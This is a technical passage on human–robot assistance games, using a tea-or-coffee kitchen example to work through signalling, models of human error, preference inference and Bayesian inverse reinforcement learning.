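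Picking up leaves for tea and beans for coffee is safer. It earns 1.8 whichever code the robot expects, provided the robot interprets an unexpected jar in the obvious way. If p is the probability that the robot expects the human's code, using the code earns 1.9p + 0.4(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 1.8 only if p is above 14/15, or about 93%. Below that, she should give up the extra 0.1 and pick up the jar that matches the drink.

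If they make drinks together repeatedly, the robot can learn her code. If it knows that she uses one of the two, the first jar she picks up shows which one, because only one code uses beans and only the other uses leaves. Until then, the robot can wait whenever she takes the kettle. If each drink is equally likely in every round, it takes two rounds on average for her to pick up a jar.

### When the leader makes mistakes

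A human's mistakes can lower the team's reward more when the robot responds to her actions. Suppose she wants coffee but absent-mindedly takes the kettle instead of the beans. If they act simultaneously, the kettle is her best choice and the robot waits, so taking it is not a mistake. If she acts first and the robot interprets the kettle as a sign that she wants tea, it fetches the teapot, and the team receives a reward of −1 instead of 1.8.

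A robot that knows how often she makes this mistake can allow for it. Let e be the probability that she takes the kettle when she wants coffee, and suppose she always takes it when she wants tea. The robot fetches the coffee press whenever it sees the beans. If it also fetches the teapot whenever it sees the kettle, as the code requires, it earns 1.9 − 1.4e on average. If it is cautious and waits whenever it sees the kettle, it earns 1.4 − 0.4e on average.

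| Probability of taking the kettle by mistake | Robot follows the code | Robot waits when it sees the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.62 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The robot should follow the code until she makes the mistake half the time, and wait after that. In general, if π_R* is the robot's half of the equilibrium and the human actually follows some other policy π′_H, then

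J(π′_H, BR(π′_H)) ≥ J(π′_H, π_R*)

because BR(π′_H) is by definition the best robot policy against π′_H, and π_R* is one of the alternatives. Adapting to the human's actual policy therefore never lowers the average payoff. It may still lower the payoff on a particular occasion: a robot that waits when it sees the kettle earns 1 instead of 2 with someone who wants tea.

This guarantee requires the robot to know her actual policy, including her mistakes. If the robot thinks e is 0.6 when it is really 0.2, it waits when it should fetch the teapot and earns 1.32 instead of 1.62. It would have done better to assume she made no mistakes. In practice, the robot has to estimate her policy, usually with a model of noisy choice.

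### Learning together over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study whether a human and a robot can learn to coordinate when they play many rounds and the human always acts first. A sequence of T goals, one for each round, is fixed before play begins. In each round:

1. The human sees the current goal and acts.
2. The robot sees her action, but not the goal, and responds.
3. Both receive and see a common reward between 0 and 1.

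Unlike in CIRL, the goal may change between rounds, the state of the world does not carry over, and the robot can learn from the rewards. It sees only the reward for the response it chose. The human knows the goal, so she can also work out what any other pair of actions would have earned.

The measure of success is assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned)

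With α = 1, the comparison is with the best joint policy, and a smaller α sets an easier target. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

Checking every pair to find the best one soon becomes impractical. With N goals, M_H human actions and M_A robot actions, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs. The drinks example has 3² × 3³ = 243 pairs, because the robot now needs a response for each object. With ten drinks and the same actions, there would be about 1.6 million.

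Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the problem by searching only over robot policies, because the human's best response to each is easy to calculate. A robot policy is like a menu with one entry for each human action, such as "if you bring the kettle, I will fetch the teapot". For each goal, the human picks the entry with the highest reward. Adding an entry never makes the menu worse, but it helps less when the menu already has more entries. This diminishing benefit makes the menu's value a submodular function, which fast algorithms can maximise approximately. They guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best value, in time polynomial in the numbers of goals, actions and rounds.

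No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. To prove this, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a game in which the human's k actions serve only as signals and each robot action satisfies some set of goals. The players must pick k robot actions that together satisfy as many goals as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the maximum is already known to be hard. The difficulty therefore remains even if the human never makes a mistake. However, the result concerns the worst cases among large games, and in a game with only 243 pairs a computer can check them all instantly.

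The 63% guarantee is also weak in the drinks example. The payoffs run from −2 to 2 and have to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best pair then earns 0.975, and 63% of this is 0.616, or about 0.47 on the original scale. A human who always takes the kettle and a robot that always waits earn 1 on the original scale.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve their guarantee without any prior agreement by giving the two players different learning algorithms. The human uses the goals so far to plan for both players, then plays her own half of the plan and rarely changes it. The robot runs a separate learner for each human action and adapts quickly. If she keeps using the kettle for tea, the robot learns by trial and error that fetching the teapot is the best response to that action. With these algorithms, regret against the 63% target grows roughly as T^(3/4).

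The rate improves to roughly √T if the players agree on some signals beforehand. Whenever the human's plan changes, she plays a secret sequence of actions to alert the robot, then spells out the robot's new policy in a shared code. For 10,000 rounds of the drinks game, the alert would take 17 actions and the policy another three. During these 20 rounds, she chooses objects for what they signal, regardless of which drink she wants. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

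These rates describe behavior in the very long run. With three actions each, the T^(3/4) bound is about 9 × T^(3/4) × log(3T), times an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, the bound would exceed T, and so guarantee nothing, until well over a billion rounds. Actual learning could be much faster, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

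Both rates also require that the goals do not depend on what the players do. If an adversary can choose each goal after seeing the earlier rounds, regret can grow in proportion to T. In one game with three goals and two signals, the players lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average. A person's next goal often depends on what the robot has just done, as when it spills the coffee and she wants a cloth. The guarantee does not cover such goals, and the impossibility result does not directly apply to them either, because they are not adversarial.

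### Would a person learn in the right way?

In this scheme, the robot only needs to know which actions it can take and observe the human's actions and the rewards. The human has to remember every past goal, know the reward for each pair of actions, solve an optimisation problem for both players and follow the solution for long stretches, which few people would do with a kitchen robot.

Part of the guarantee still holds if the human follows a fixed policy and does not react to the robot. The robot's learners will approach the best response to that policy, because their regret bound does not depend on how she chose it. But her policy limits how much the team can earn. If she always takes the kettle, the robot learns to wait and the team earns 1.

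It would not be enough for her to minimise ordinary regret, which compares her results with what her other actions would have earned against the same robot. If she always takes the kettle and the robot always waits, neither has any ordinary regret, since neither could do better by changing actions alone, but they earn 0.9 less per round than the best pair. Assistance regret with α at 63% would not count this shortfall, because the 1 they earn is already above its target of 0.47.

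Even ordinary regret minimisation is a strong assumption about people. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) uses regret minimisation to estimate hidden features of players from their behaviour, but calls the assumption "far from trivial" because players need enough information and skill to keep their regret low. The method therefore assumes only that players are less likely to have high regret than low regret.

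In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) used simulations to test what happens when the robot is wrong about how the human learns. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards. In each round, the human suggested an arm, and the robot decided which arm to pull after seeing her suggestion. Only the human saw the resulting reward. Unlike in an assistance game, she had to learn her own preferences by trial and error.

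The human who learned best alone was not always the best partner. One simulated human followed a rule called win-stay-lose-shift: she suggested the same arm again if it had just given a reward, and otherwise switched to another at random. Alone, she would never settle on the best arm. But the robot can always tell from her next suggestion whether the last pull gave a reward, so it can learn as if it saw the rewards itself. With four arms and 50 rounds, this pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

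This worked because the robot knew her rule. Another simulated human usually picked the arm with the best results so far and occasionally explored at random. A robot with the right model of her raised her total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed she already knew her preferences and only made random slips lowered it by 3.95. Chan and colleagues prove that this assumption can cause lasting harm. If the robot always pulls the arm she has suggested most often, and she always suggests the arm that has done best so far, they can settle on the worse arm and never try the better one again.

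Chan and colleagues also changed the order of moves. In one version, the human and the robot took turns pulling arms. In another, the robot moved first in each round and either pulled an arm itself or let the human pull one, so it could learn from her only by giving up its own turn. Robots with the right model still helped three of the four imperfect learners in both versions. But win-stay-lose-shift was less appealing, because the human now pulled the arms herself instead of just suggesting them, and she might have to give up a reward each time she signaled to the robot.

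## Models of a human leader who makes mistakes

Most models of an imperfect human start with a person who calculates every action's value correctly and takes the best one, then alter one step of that process. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) change one part of the Bellman update at a time: how the person picks an action, what they expect to happen next, how large a reward seems to them, or how much they care about the future.

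### Noisy choice

Written out in full, the Boltzmann rule gives action a in state s the probability

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b open to her. Only the differences between Q-values matter. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

An ε-greedy human takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all m actions, including the best one. Each of the worse actions therefore has probability ε/m.

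The table compares the two rules for a human who wants tea and thinks only about her own part of the task. The kettle is worth 1, the tea leaves 0.8 and the coffee beans 0.

| | Kettle | Tea leaves | Coffee beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boltzmann, β = 0** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Boltzmann, β = 1** | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| **Boltzmann, β = 5** | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| **ε-greedy, ε = 0.3** | 80% | 10% | 10% |

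With β = 5, she often takes the leaves, which are nearly as good as the kettle, and almost never takes the beans. The ε-greedy human takes the leaves and the beans equally often. Boltzmann choice suits hurried judgements and choices between options of similar value, while ε-greedy choice suits slips unrelated to the stakes, such as reaching for the wrong jar while talking. ε-greedy choice leaves out the extra care that people take when a mistake would be serious.

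Some human data support models in which errors become rarer as the right answer becomes clearer. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses the choices of 221 people who judged which of two cages a sample came from. A logit model, which has the same form as Boltzmann choice, fitted much better than a model with fixed cutoffs. The cutoff model fitted worst when the evidence made the answer almost certain. Both models had four parameters, but the cutoff model was less flexible because its cutoffs had to be whole numbers. The study did not test ε-greedy choice directly.

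Game theorists call the Boltzmann rule logit quantal response. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player applies it to the payoffs they expect against the other player's equally noisy strategy. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) compares this equilibrium with a new one in which the players' choices can be correlated. The new version fitted twelve games between people much better. However, it has four adjustable parameters per game, while the outcome frequencies in each game contain only three independent numbers, so the close fit is weak evidence that it would predict a new game. Quantal response equilibrium did better in human–AI games designed to make the two sides' choices independent.

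A single β also implies that the human is equally reliable in every state. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces it with a function β(s), so the model can represent someone who makes fewer mistakes at the stove than at the cupboard. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to people who compare the outputs of AI models. It proposes varying β, which standard methods keep fixed, so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

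A fixed β also does not account for learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) therefore applies the Boltzmann formula to a person's estimate of the reward and assumes that this estimate approaches the true reward over time. A newcomer to the kitchen then makes fewer mistakes as she learns what is worth doing, even if β stays the same.

### Mistakes that repeat

Both noisy models assume that mistakes are independent of each other. If the tea drinker with β = 5 takes the leaves five mornings in a row, the Boltzmann model gives that run a probability of about 1 in 730. On the sixth morning, it still gives the leaves a probability of only 27%, although anyone watching would expect the drinker to take them again.

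Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the problem with a commuter who takes route A four days running although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model that knows where she is going still predicts route B for the fifth day. They propose giving probabilities to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but she now has one policy and keeps to it. Each time she takes route A, policies that favour route A become more probable by Bayes' rule, and the model soon expects her to take it again.

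They tested this in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The new model predicted people's moves far more accurately than the Boltzmann model and about as well as one trained on much more human data. An AI partner using the new model also worked better with a simulated teammate than a partner using the Boltzmann model did. Both models assume people are usually close to optimal, so neither would suit someone who plays very badly.

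### Distorted treatment of risk

The Boltzmann model always gives the best action the highest probability. If most people choose the worse of two options, the closest prediction it can make is an even split. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik et al., 2020) argues that people often choose this way when outcomes are uncertain, and uses cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, to describe their choices.

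In this model, people distort both rewards and probabilities. A gain R feels like Rᵃ, and a loss of the same size feels like −λRᵇ. The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1, so large amounts feel less different from one another than they are, and λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than gains. A chance p of winning a single prize counts as

w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

When c is below 1, this usually overstates small probabilities and understates large ones. Kwon and colleagues add up the distorted values and use the totals in the Boltzmann formula instead of the true expected rewards.

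In one task, a person and a robot arm stack cups. A stable tower earns 20 points for certain. An unstable tower earns 105 points but collapses 80% of the time, so it is worth 21 on average. If a = 0.5 and probabilities are undistorted, the person values the unstable tower at 0.2 × √105 = 2.05 and the stable one at √20 = 4.47, so she builds the stable tower. If c = 0.6 and rewards are undistorted, she treats the 20% chance as 26% and values the unstable tower at 27.4, which is more than its true average. The theory can therefore produce either caution or boldness, depending on the parameters.

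Kwon and colleagues first tested it in an online driving scenario with 30 participants. Each was returning a rental car and had to choose whether to stop or accelerate at a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a late-return fine. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. They also varied the time limit and what they told participants about the odds. Most people stopped in every condition, although accelerating was the better choice when the light turned red only 5% of the time. When the options differed widely in expected reward, people chose the better one in 93% of trials, so they were generally trying to do well.

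The researchers compared the models by measuring the gap between predicted and actual choices on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3. All of this advantage came from the 5% condition, and the models did not differ significantly at 95%. In an online version of the cup task with 50 participants, the risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the Boltzmann model −1.3.

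Ten people then stacked cups with a real robot arm. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with the robot using the Boltzmann model and one with it using the risk-aware model. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and the Boltzmann robot often got in their way because it predicted they would build the other one and reached for cups accordingly. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled less far, and both differences were statistically significant. People also slightly preferred the risk-aware robot, but that difference was not statistically significant.

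The accuracy scores should be read with some caution because, in both online studies, the researchers fitted the models to the same choices they used to score them, which favours the model with more parameters. A smaller maze study avoided this by fitting the models to each of 17 people's moves in one game and testing them on another, and the risk-aware model still did better. People took risks in some places and avoided them in others. Twelve of the 17 passed up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, while 15 settled for about 0.9 rather than take a reward of 1.6 that carried a 5% risk of losing 10.

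Prospect theory doesn't account for slips or for mistakes made when outcomes are certain. To use it, the robot must also know the rewards and probabilities the human leader faces.

### Mistaken beliefs about the world

A person may choose sensibly given what she believes and still choose badly because her beliefs are wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan model one such error, the illusion of control, by replacing the true probability P(s′) of each next state with

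Pₙ(s′) = P(s′)ⁿ / Σ P(s″)ⁿ

When n is above 1, she overestimates the probability of the most likely outcome. Suppose she can carry two full cups at once or make two trips. Carrying both is worth 2 if nothing spills and −1 if something does, while making two trips is worth 1. If the chance of a spill is 40%, carrying both is worth 0.8 on average, so she should make two trips. With n = 2, she believes the chance is only 31% and values carrying both at 1.08, so she carries both.

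They model optimism in a similar way, by multiplying each probability by exp(ω × the value of that outcome) and rescaling. With ω = 1, she would be 97% sure of not spilling anything.

A false-belief model explains mistakes that the human makes confidently and every time, and a robot that knows her belief can predict them exactly. The model does not explain slips or temptation. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) gives the example of a person who sets out for a vegan restaurant, passes a doughnut shop, gives in and regrets it. She knows where the shops are, but her preferences change when she gets close to the doughnuts.

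A false belief can lead to the same behaviour as a distorted attitude to risk. A driver who stops at a light that rarely turns red may believe that it often does, or may know the odds and give the small chance of red too much weight. Telling her the odds should change her behaviour only in the first case. A belief can also be wrong without being biased. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) models people who choose between two options with unknown success rates and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Someone who initially considers every success rate equally likely and sees one success in one attempt should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability 2/3. If the true rate is 0.3, her estimate is far too high even though she reasoned correctly.

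### Limited reasoning about the partner

Level-k models limit how far a person thinks about what others will do. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering the partner, and a player at level k best-responds to a partner at level k − 1:

π_k = BR(π_(k−1))

Suppose the human in the drinks game thinks that the robot picks one of its three actions at random. She then expects the robot to add (1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −0.33 on average, whatever she takes. If she wants tea, she values the kettle at 0.67, the leaves at 0.47 and the beans at −0.33, so she takes the kettle. She would also take it if she wanted coffee. She judges the objects correctly but doesn't realize that the robot will respond to what she picks up.

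Level-k models capture this kind of shallow planning. In their basic form, they leave out slips and false beliefs about the task, because each player responds perfectly to the partner she imagines. They also depend heavily on the level-0 rule. GameNet, a neural network for predicting how people play games, has one part meant to represent level-0 behaviour. *ElementaryNet* (2025) proves that this part can reproduce, as closely as desired, a noisy best response to a partner who pursues his own highest possible payoff. If level 0 can already include reasoning about the partner, the number of levels a researcher fits on top of it is hard to interpret.

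### Two separate failures

A leader can make a mistake by choosing a poor action for her own part of the task or by failing to foresee how the robot will respond. In the drinks game, a human can make either mistake without the other. Suppose she wrongly believes the kettle is already on the stove and therefore sees no value in fetching it. The next table shows the team's average payoff when the robot knows her policy and best-responds to it.

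| | She foresees the robot's response | She ignores the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **She values the kettle correctly** | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| **She thinks the kettle is useless** | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With neither failing, she takes the kettle for tea and the beans for coffee. If she values the kettle correctly but ignores the robot, she always takes the kettle and the robot learns nothing. If she foresees the robot's response but is wrong about the kettle, she takes the leaves for tea and the beans for coffee, which lowers the team's payoff by only 0.1. With both failings, she makes the same choices, because each jar now seems the most useful object in its own right. If she ignores the robot, her mistake about the kettle therefore raises the team's payoff from 1.0 to 1.8, so correcting only one failing can make the team worse off.

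Çelikok and colleagues describe another human who has only the second failing, in a game where the machine moves first and the human can override it at a penalty. Their "machine-optimistic" human plans well by her own understanding of the task, but she assumes that the machine will do what she would do from the next step onwards. She may therefore allow a questionable move because she wrongly expects the machine to follow it with a sensible one.

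Experiments with people suggest that both noisy choices and limited reasoning matter. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) analyses a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. It compares a model with noisy choices but accurate expectations about the other player, a model with limited levels of reasoning but no noise, and a model with both. The combined model fitted best under all three ways of collecting people's choices. In the model without noise, the average level of reasoning was 1.25. The players had separate payoffs, though, so these figures may not carry over to people who share a goal with a robot.

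### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

Kwon and colleagues counted the stable tower as suboptimal because it earned fewer points on average. But the difference was only one point, and someone who dislikes watching towers collapse would be right to build it. A person who chooses the stable tower can be misjudging the points or correctly pursuing another goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. They describe the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observer has to work out R from the resulting policy, π = p(R), alone.

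Without further assumptions, every reward function R is consistent with the observed policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. If the observer acts on its guess about R, then whichever policy it follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they find that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are always among the simplest:

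- She wants nothing and follows π regardless.
- She wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and always takes the most rewarding action.
- She wants only to avoid what π prescribes, and always takes the least rewarding action.

Each absurd explanation of the human's behavior needs a description of her policy π and a few more lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because any planner and reward function that fit her behavior can be used to generate π. A realistic explanation would also have to specify how strong each of her biases is and which of her habits count as biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer than the absurd ones.

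They also prove that choosing the simplest explanation cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative. If a planner and a reward function fit the human's behaviour, so does the negative of that reward function, paired with a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then plans in the same way. The second description is longer by little more than two minus signs. In the drinks game, a human who always picks up the beans may want coffee and either be signalling this to the robot or believe that the kettle is useless. She may also want tea and reliably choose the worst object for it.

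The conjecture about realistic explanations is the weakest part of the argument. A true account of a person's goals and biases may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complicated as hers. Reasoning similar to the conjecture's would also suggest that physicists cannot use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, and few physicists would accept that. The problem of opposites remains despite this objection, because the two opposite descriptions are almost equally long.

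People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. A robot's designer can also supply such assumptions. One is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person is more likely to choose a better action than a worse one, and this rules out the reversed planner.

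Another option is to look at how a person decides as well as what she does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, she wanted the money. If she judged from Bob's confident manner that she would probably lose, and called for that reason, she wanted to flatter him. This method works only if the observer can tell what the steps in her reasoning refer to, and that is hard to determine from a human brain.

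Wrong assumptions can also do harm. In their simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could lead to worse conclusions about her goals than ignoring her behaviour. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the model that assumed only noise.

With the right model, though, mistakes can be useful evidence of what the human wants. A flawless human who ignores the robot takes the kettle for either drink, so her choice doesn't show which she wants. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, she takes the leaves 27% of the time when she wants tea and 0.5% of the time when she wants coffee. A robot that sees her take the leaves can then be 98% sure she wants tea, and the team's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.20. Chan, Critch and Dragan found the same effect in 20 randomly generated decision problems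 with 64 possible reward functions each. Given 30 observed steps, every kind of irrationality they tried except distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about the goal than perfect rationality did. They used simulated people because experimenters, like the robot, cannot check what a real person wants without making assumptions about how she errs.

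## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as an approximate best response

To best-respond exactly, a follower robot must know the human's actual policy, including her mistakes, and plan for everything it may learn later. In practice, it replaces her policy with a model such as Boltzmann-rational choice. Instead of planning for future learning, it uses Bayesian IRL to infer the current probability of each goal from her actions, then takes the action that is best on average under those probabilities.

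### What the exact calculation involves

Suppose the human has just taken action a in state s. The robot revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a | s, θ)

Here π_H(a | s, θ) is the probability that she takes a when her goal is θ, so the robot cannot do this step correctly without her policy. It then chooses the action aᴿ that maximises

Σ b′(θ) × R(s, a, aᴿ; θ) + γ × E[V(s′, b′)]

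The sum over possible goals gives the expected immediate reward. V(s′, b′) is the most reward the team can expect from the next state s′ onwards if the robot enters it with belief b′. V is hard to compute because it must be known for every belief the robot might reach. A belief over ten drinks has nine numbers that can vary continuously, and each action the human might take next leads to a different belief.

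### From actions to probabilities

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who watches an expert act alone. The observer knows how the world works but not the reward function R. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise her total reward and that her policy stays the same over time. The method then has three ingredients:

1. The prior P(R) says how probable each reward function was before the observer saw anything.
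2. The likelihood says how probable the observed actions are under each reward function. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, it is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of all her observed actions, calculated from the optimal Q-values for R.
3. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

The prior lets a designer encode what she already knows about the rewards. If most states probably have no reward, she can use a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. If the task has a few goals and many worthless states, she can use one that favours the two ends of the reward range. For computer adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, such as two states in which the player has the treasure and only the lock on a door differs, because that difference rarely matters.

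With two drinks, the robot can calculate the posterior directly. But a general reward function has a separate number for every state, and no computer can check all the combinations. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a random walk through the possible reward functions and visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

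1. Start from a random reward function and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a small change, such as raising the reward of one state by a fixed step.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps because the change was small.
4. Move to the new reward function if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one, and otherwise stay.
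5. Repeat many times and average the reward functions visited.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior over N states, the walk settles down in a number of steps proportional to N², provided that no reward is larger than a constant divided by N. Shrinking the rewards to meet this limit without raising β amounts to assuming a noisier person. The guarantee is therefore weaker than they suggest when they say the limit hardly matters because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. The proof also treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it depends on R. Without that denominator, a reward function that makes every action valuable would score highly even if it did not explain the person's choices.

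In experiments on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Bayesian IRL recovered rewards and policies much better than an earlier IRL algorithm. The simulated experts were not Boltzmann-rational. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The human model can therefore be somewhat wrong and still be useful. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a newer sampler that moves through Q-values instead of rewards, so each step takes less computation. The method also works in continuous spaces.

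### Choosing an action without planning to learn

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that if the observer will learn nothing more, it should act as if the posterior mean were the true reward function. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so its average over the posterior equals the policy's value under the posterior mean reward.

A robot that works alongside a person does keep learning. A common shortcut for this case is to calculate Q_θ, the value of each action if the robot knew the goal θ from the next step on, and choose the action with the highest average:

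Σ b(θ) × Q_θ(s, a, aᴿ)

Planning researchers call this rule QMDP. It assumes the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants will vanish after one step, whatever the robot does, so the robot has no incentive to spend effort reducing it.

Suppose the human has taken the kettle, and the robot considers tea and coffee equally likely. It has two steps in which to fetch one vessel. It can also ask which drink she wants, which takes one step and reduces the reward by 0.1. The table shows the reward a robot would expect to add with each first move under three assumptions about what it will learn.

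| First move | Learns only by asking (correct) | Knows the goal after one step | Never learns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask** | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Fetch either vessel** | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Asking is the best move, but the robot waits under either simplification. QMDP assumes the robot will know the drink by the next step, so it waits. In a longer task, it would keep waiting for the same reason.

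The loss is smaller when the human reveals her goal anyway. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, simulated a human and a robot clearing objects from a workspace, moving simultaneously. The robot used Bayesian IRL to learn which objects the human preferred to handle. One version planned with its average reward, and another also received a bonus for reaching states where it could learn a lot from her next action. With rational humans who ignored the robot's learning, the bonus reduced reward in the first of six rounds, after which both versions performed optimally. With noisy humans (β = 1), the bonus reduced reward in the first two rounds and at most slightly improved it later.

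In one round of the tea-or-coffee game, the robot acts only once, so it has no use for later information. Choosing the action with the highest posterior expected value is then an exact best response if its model of the human is right.

### The tea-or-coffee game with a noisy human

Suppose the human is literal and Boltzmann-rational with β = 5. She takes the kettle with probability 0.727, the right ingredient with probability 0.268 and the wrong one with probability 0.005.

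If the robot sees the kettle, it learns nothing and waits. If it sees the tea leaves, its belief in tea rises from 0.5 to

0.268 / (0.268 + 0.005) = 0.98

Fetching the teapot then adds 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.95 on average, so the robot fetches it. Over both drinks, her own actions are worth 0.727 × 1 + 0.268 × 0.8 = 0.94. The robot adds 0.268 × 1 − 0.005 × 2 = 0.26, for a total of 1.20. The next table gives the results for other values of β, and some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

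| β | Human's part | Robot's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The human's contribution to the total always rises as she makes fewer mistakes. The robot's contribution rises and then falls, because the robot learns little about what a very noisy human wants from seeing her pick up a jar, and an almost perfect human hardly ever picks one up. The team does better with a noisy human than with a perfect one whenever β is above about 1.65, and the total peaks at about 1.21 when β is just over 4.

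This benefit depends on the kind of mistake. Taking the leaves instead of the kettle is only 0.2 worse for her, and she makes this mistake far more often when she wants tea. If she picked up each jar equally often whatever she wanted, her mistakes would take the same effort but give the robot no information about her goal.

### Why errors can reveal preferences

Chan and colleagues explain the effect using the mutual information between a person's policy and her goal. Learning for certain which of two equally likely drinks she wants provides one bit of information. In the example, a single choice provides an average of 0.06 bits at β = 1, 0.24 bits at β = 5, and none without noise.

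They prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, even with one state and two actions. Suppose one action is always better, but by a different margin for each goal. A perfectly rational person always takes it, so her policy is the same for every goal. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a different probability for each goal, so an observer who knew these probabilities exactly could identify the goal, however many goals there were. But a robot sees only individual actions, and needs many of them to estimate the probabilities. At β = 5, if the human wants the same drink every time, the robot has to wait almost four rounds on average to see her pick up a jar.

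Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever preferences she had, so Bayesian IRL learned almost nothing from her behavior. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the robot gained about half the information it lacked. Their measure counts only what the robot learns, and a person who shares a car with the robot might prefer the driver who plans seven steps ahead.

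Noise can also reveal how much a person prefers one thing to another. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, study a leader who wants to learn a follower's payoffs. The follower chooses by quantal response, with a rationality parameter λ that plays the same role as β. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is then λ times the difference in their payoffs. A tea drinker with β = 5 takes the kettle 73% of the time and the leaves 27%, which gives

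ln(0.727 / 0.268) / 5 = 0.2

This is exactly how much more the kettle is worth to her. If she were perfectly rational, her choices would show only that she prefers the kettle.

If the leader can see the follower's probabilities directly, it needs only as many commitments as it has actions, however many actions the follower has. If it sees a single action each time, the number of observations it needs is proportional to

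m log(mn / δ) / (ρε²)

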